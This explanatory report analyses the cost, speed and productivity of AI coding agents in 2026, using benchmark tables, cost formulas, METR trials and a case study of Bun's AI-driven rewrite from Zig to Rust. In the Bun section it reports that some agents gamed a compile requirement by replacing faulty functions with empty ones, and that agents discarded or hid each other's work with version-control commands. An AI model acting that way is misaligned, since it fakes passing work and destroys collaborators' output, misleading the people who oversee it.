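Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode currently doubles the price of input and output and generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At the normal setting, Fable 5.2 is up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

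In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.2 generating 103 tokens per second at its highest effort setting. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 4,600 words a minute, or 12 times the speed Steinhardt assumed for human thought. His median forecast for 2030 was 5 times human speed. But the model reasons for nearly four minutes before the first word of its answer appears, and an agent also spends time running tests and waiting for other programs.

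### From tokens to tasks

Models use different numbers of tokens for the same work, so a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low cost per task. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same input and output token prices and the same score on a set of coding tasks, but GPT-6 Astra cost about 60% as much per task because it used fewer tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex* gives newer figures for both companies' agents. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons and checks its work.

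| Model and effort | Overall score | FrontierCode score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, max | 56 | 44 | $44.22 | 2.2 hours |
| Fable 5.2, extra high | 58 | 49 | $15.47 | 53 minutes |
| Fable 5.2, high | 58 | 49 | $7.51 | 31 minutes |
| Fable 5.2, medium | 53 | 36 | $2.89 | 15 minutes |
| Fable 5.2, low | 48 | 31 | $2.49 | 13 minutes |
| Fable 5.1, max | 52 | 33 | $11.70 | 36 minutes |
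| GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high | 53 | 43 | $3.20 | 17 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium | 49 | 40 | $1.20 | 12 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, medium | 45 | 36 | $0.57 | 8 minutes |

The same model can cost nearly 18 times as much at one setting as at another. Fable 5.2 doesn't do best at its highest setting, perhaps because an attempt that runs past the time limit scores zero. The high and extra high settings have identical scores on all three parts of the index, so one of those rows may contain a mistake.

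Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains that the firm runs each of 322 tasks three times, calculates cost by multiplying the tokens used by list prices, and counts all the time an agent is running. The tasks include 124 questions about how an existing project works, so they cover more than writing code. Coding makes up only 25% of the firm's better-known Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so that index's averages for Fable 5.2 at max effort, $26.54 and 44 minutes per task, are not coding figures. Many programmers pay for a subscription instead of buying tokens, as Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* points out, so their cost per task may be very different.

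Fast mode is worth its price mainly when a programmer is waiting for the result. If a model spends 20 minutes of a 31-minute task generating tokens, fast mode would cut those 20 minutes to 8 and add about $7.50 to the bill. The 12 minutes saved are worth $30 for a programmer whose time is worth $150 an hour, but a programmer who does something else in the meantime saves very little.

### Cost per accepted result

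An agent's bill covers attempts, while an employer needs a result that somebody will accept. If each attempt has the same chance of acceptance, the average cost is

cost per accepted result = (model cost per attempt + review cost per attempt) / acceptance rate

At an acceptance rate of 50%, a team needs two attempts on average and pays for the model and the reviewer twice.

Two jobs that would each take an expert one hour ($150) illustrate the effect of review. The first is a script that converts data files, and checking it with some test files takes two minutes ($5). The second is a change to a payment system, which takes 30 minutes ($75) to review properly. The table uses the benchmark's costs per task and treats the FrontierCode scores as acceptance rates (40% for GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort and 49% for Fable 5.2 at high effort).

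| | File converter | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium effort | $16 | $191 |
| Fable 5.2, high effort | $26 | $168 |
| Expert writes it, no review | $150 | $150 |

AI is 6 to 10 times cheaper than the expert for the file converter but slightly more expensive for the payment system. The cheaper model is the better choice only for the file converter. Once a review takes more than about 11 minutes, which costs about $27, Fable's higher acceptance rate saves more money than its tokens cost.

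For the payment system, Fable's tokens make up only 9% of the total cost. If they were free, the job would still cost $153. The reviewer would spend about an hour on two rounds of review, which is as long as writing the change would have taken. Including the agent's time, the job would take about two hours.

These results depend heavily on the acceptance rate. FrontierCode scores acceptable patches between 70% and 100%, so an average score of 49% means between 49% and 70% of attempts were acceptable. Fable beats the expert on the payment system if the acceptance rate is above 55%.

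The comparison also assumes that nobody reviews the expert's work. That is realistic for a programmer working alone, but most teams review everyone's code. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches, and at that rate the expert's change would cost (150 + 75) / 0.68, or $331. This figure is too high because people revise a rejected patch instead of starting again, but agents can also revise their patches. The formula also leaves out the time spent writing a good request and the cost of faults that reviewers miss.

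### The Bun rewrite

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Its command-line tool gets more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the language Zig to Rust. His account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), is detailed, but it describes his employer's product. He discloses in it that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

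Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and Bun had a steady stream of crashes and leaks from memory that it released twice, too early or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner thought a rewrite by hand would stop all other work on it for a year. He proceeded in four stages:

1. He talked with Claude for about three hours about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
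2. After a trial with three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.
3. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They ran Bun's tests and repaired the failures until every test passed on every platform.

About 64 agents worked at once and wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

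Sumner still had to step in. Early on, agents sharing a folder kept hiding or discarding each other's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. In such cases he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

He merged the result after 11 days, 6,778 commits (saved sets of changes) and more than a million added lines, according to Bun's own statistics. On Linux the tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks, and nobody had skipped or deleted a test to make the suite pass. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000, which Fable 5's list prices reproduce:

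| Tokens | Amount | Cost at Fable 5 prices | Cost at Fable 5.2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, not cached | 5.9 billion | $59,000 | $47,200 |
| Cache reads | 72 billion | $72,000 | $14,400 |
| Output | 690 million | $34,500 | $27,600 |
| Total | | $165,500 | $89,200 |

Generating output accounted for about a fifth of the cost, and rereading cached text was the largest part. The agents produced roughly 690 output tokens for every line of code they added. Welsh's 2023 estimate of AI's cost assumed 10 per line because it counted only the tokens in the final code.

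Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year. At Welsh's figure of $312,000 a year for an engineer, they would have cost $936,000, nearly six times as much as the tokens. Sumner's own 11 days would add about $13,000 to the cost of using AI. The human figure is a guess, since no second team did the job by hand, but Sumner is well placed to make it because he wrote the first version of Bun himself in a year, without AI.

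The project suited AI unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, and the tests were in TypeScript, so they worked whatever language Bun was written in. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial enabling factor. It meant that checking each attempt took almost no effort, as with the file converter. A team building a new product has no finished program to compare it with.

#### What went wrong afterwards

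By 8 July, people had found 19 bugs that the rewrite introduced, and Bun's team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion, a check that something is true. The agents used a kind of Rust assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so those builds never added the file and live reloading broke for some users. Development builds kept the assertion and worked normally.

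In another case, an agent left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects exceeded that limit. Neither the reviewing agents nor more than a million checks caught these faults.

About 4% of the Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks, which allow operations whose safety the compiler can't guarantee. Sumner expects that share to fall as the team rewrites the literal translation in a more natural Rust style. The $165,000 doesn't cover that rewriting, the 11 rounds of AI security review since the merge, or the continuous testing with random inputs, which has led to about 15 more fixes.

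The new version nevertheless fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release. After 2,000 builds of a test project in one process, it used 609 MB of memory, down from 6,745 MB. It also ran 2% to 5% faster in Bun's benchmarks. Claude Code had been running on it since 17 June, but it was still a preview for other users in early July.

Relying on one company's model risks losing access to it, and the price doesn't include that risk. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Anthropic's Fable was unavailable for a time because of US export controls. Anthropic later restored access.

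### Why bills rise while prices fall

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of a fixed level of AI ability fell, using six benchmarks and three years of prices up to March 2025. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch warned that the fastest declines were all recent and might not last.

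Part of such a price decline comes from cheaper hardware and part from better methods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) separates the two by dividing the price trend for models with public weights by the improvement in hardware prices. For example, if the price of a result fell sixfold while computing became 1.5 times cheaper, better methods would account for the remaining factor of four.

The figures for coding agents suggest that their cost is falling rapidly. Fable 5.1 scored 52 on the Coding Agent Index at $11.70 a task, and ten weeks later Fable 5.2 scored 53 at $2.89. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop because it uses the older model's most expensive setting and a moderate setting of the newer one.

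But for a user who always chooses the maximum setting, the cost per task rose from $11.70 to $44.22, even though input and output tokens became 20% cheaper, because Fable 5.2 used 24 million tokens per task instead of 6.7 million. Similarly, Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per Intelligence Index task than Fable 5 despite much cheaper cache reads, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens.

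The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will persist, because reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer outputs well. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given ability still falls quickly and that the data behind Ord's argument is limited. Both can be right, since tasks that were hard last year become cheap while the hardest new tasks use more tokens than ever.

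Lower prices also make new work worthwhile. Sumner writes that Bun's team would never have done the rewrite by hand and would realistically have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. The $165,000 was therefore extra spending on a better product, not a saving of $771,000 in wages. If the price of each task falls by 90% and a company runs fifteen times as many tasks, its total spending rises by 50%.

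### Trials with working programmers

Benchmarks don't include the time people spend explaining a task, waiting and correcting the result. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial that measured the whole process. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

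Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Yet the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026), so people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them are weak evidence. The developers knew their projects very well, which left the AI less to contribute, and the models are now far out of date.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) reports the results as changes in the time a task took:

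| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it considers its data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they might have to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

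If developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can miss almost all of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it, plus two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 19.2, or by 66%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial measures a reduction of only 5%.

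Time has also become harder to measure. Some developers run several agents at once and work on something else while they wait, so it isn't clear how many minutes belong to each task. Some also told METR that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, so comparing times alone can mislead. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each person always uses AI or never does. Its second trial ended before Fable 5 or GPT-6 came out, so it doesn't measure what current agents can do.

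### From one programmer to a whole team

Even a large gain for each programmer may hardly change how much a team delivers, because writing code is only part of the work. Dubach puts it at 25% to 35%. The rest includes finding out what users need, agreeing on a design, reviewing, testing and releasing. Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers with many processors, gives the overall gain:

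speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the work that becomes faster and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. If writing code is 30% of the work and AI doubles its speed, the speedup is 1 / (0.70 + 0.15), or 1.18, so the team delivers 18% more. If writing code took no time, the team would deliver 43% more. Dubach puts the gain from a doubling at 15% to 25% at most, slightly above what the formula gives for his range.

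The formula holds only if the rest of the work stays the same, but the amount of review can grow. Suppose a team writes five changes a day and can review six. If AI doubles the number of changes to ten, the team still releases only six a day, 20% more than before, and four more join the queue every day. The programmers would truthfully report that they write twice as much code. Reviewers can hurry, but then more faults reach users.

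A team can also lose some of the gain by doing less valuable work. Some developers in METR's second trial switched to tasks that suited AI once they had agents. Finishing twice as many tasks doesn't double the value if many of the extra ones wouldn't have been worth doing by hand.

But the share of work that AI can speed up can grow beyond 30%, because agents now also write tests, look for bugs, review code and draft documentation. If they doubled the speed of 80% of the work, the same formula would give a speedup of 1.67. Bun's rewrite had a much larger speedup because agents also did most of the reviewing, code was accepted based on whether it passed the tests, and one person had the authority to merge a million lines, which few companies would allow for a payment system.
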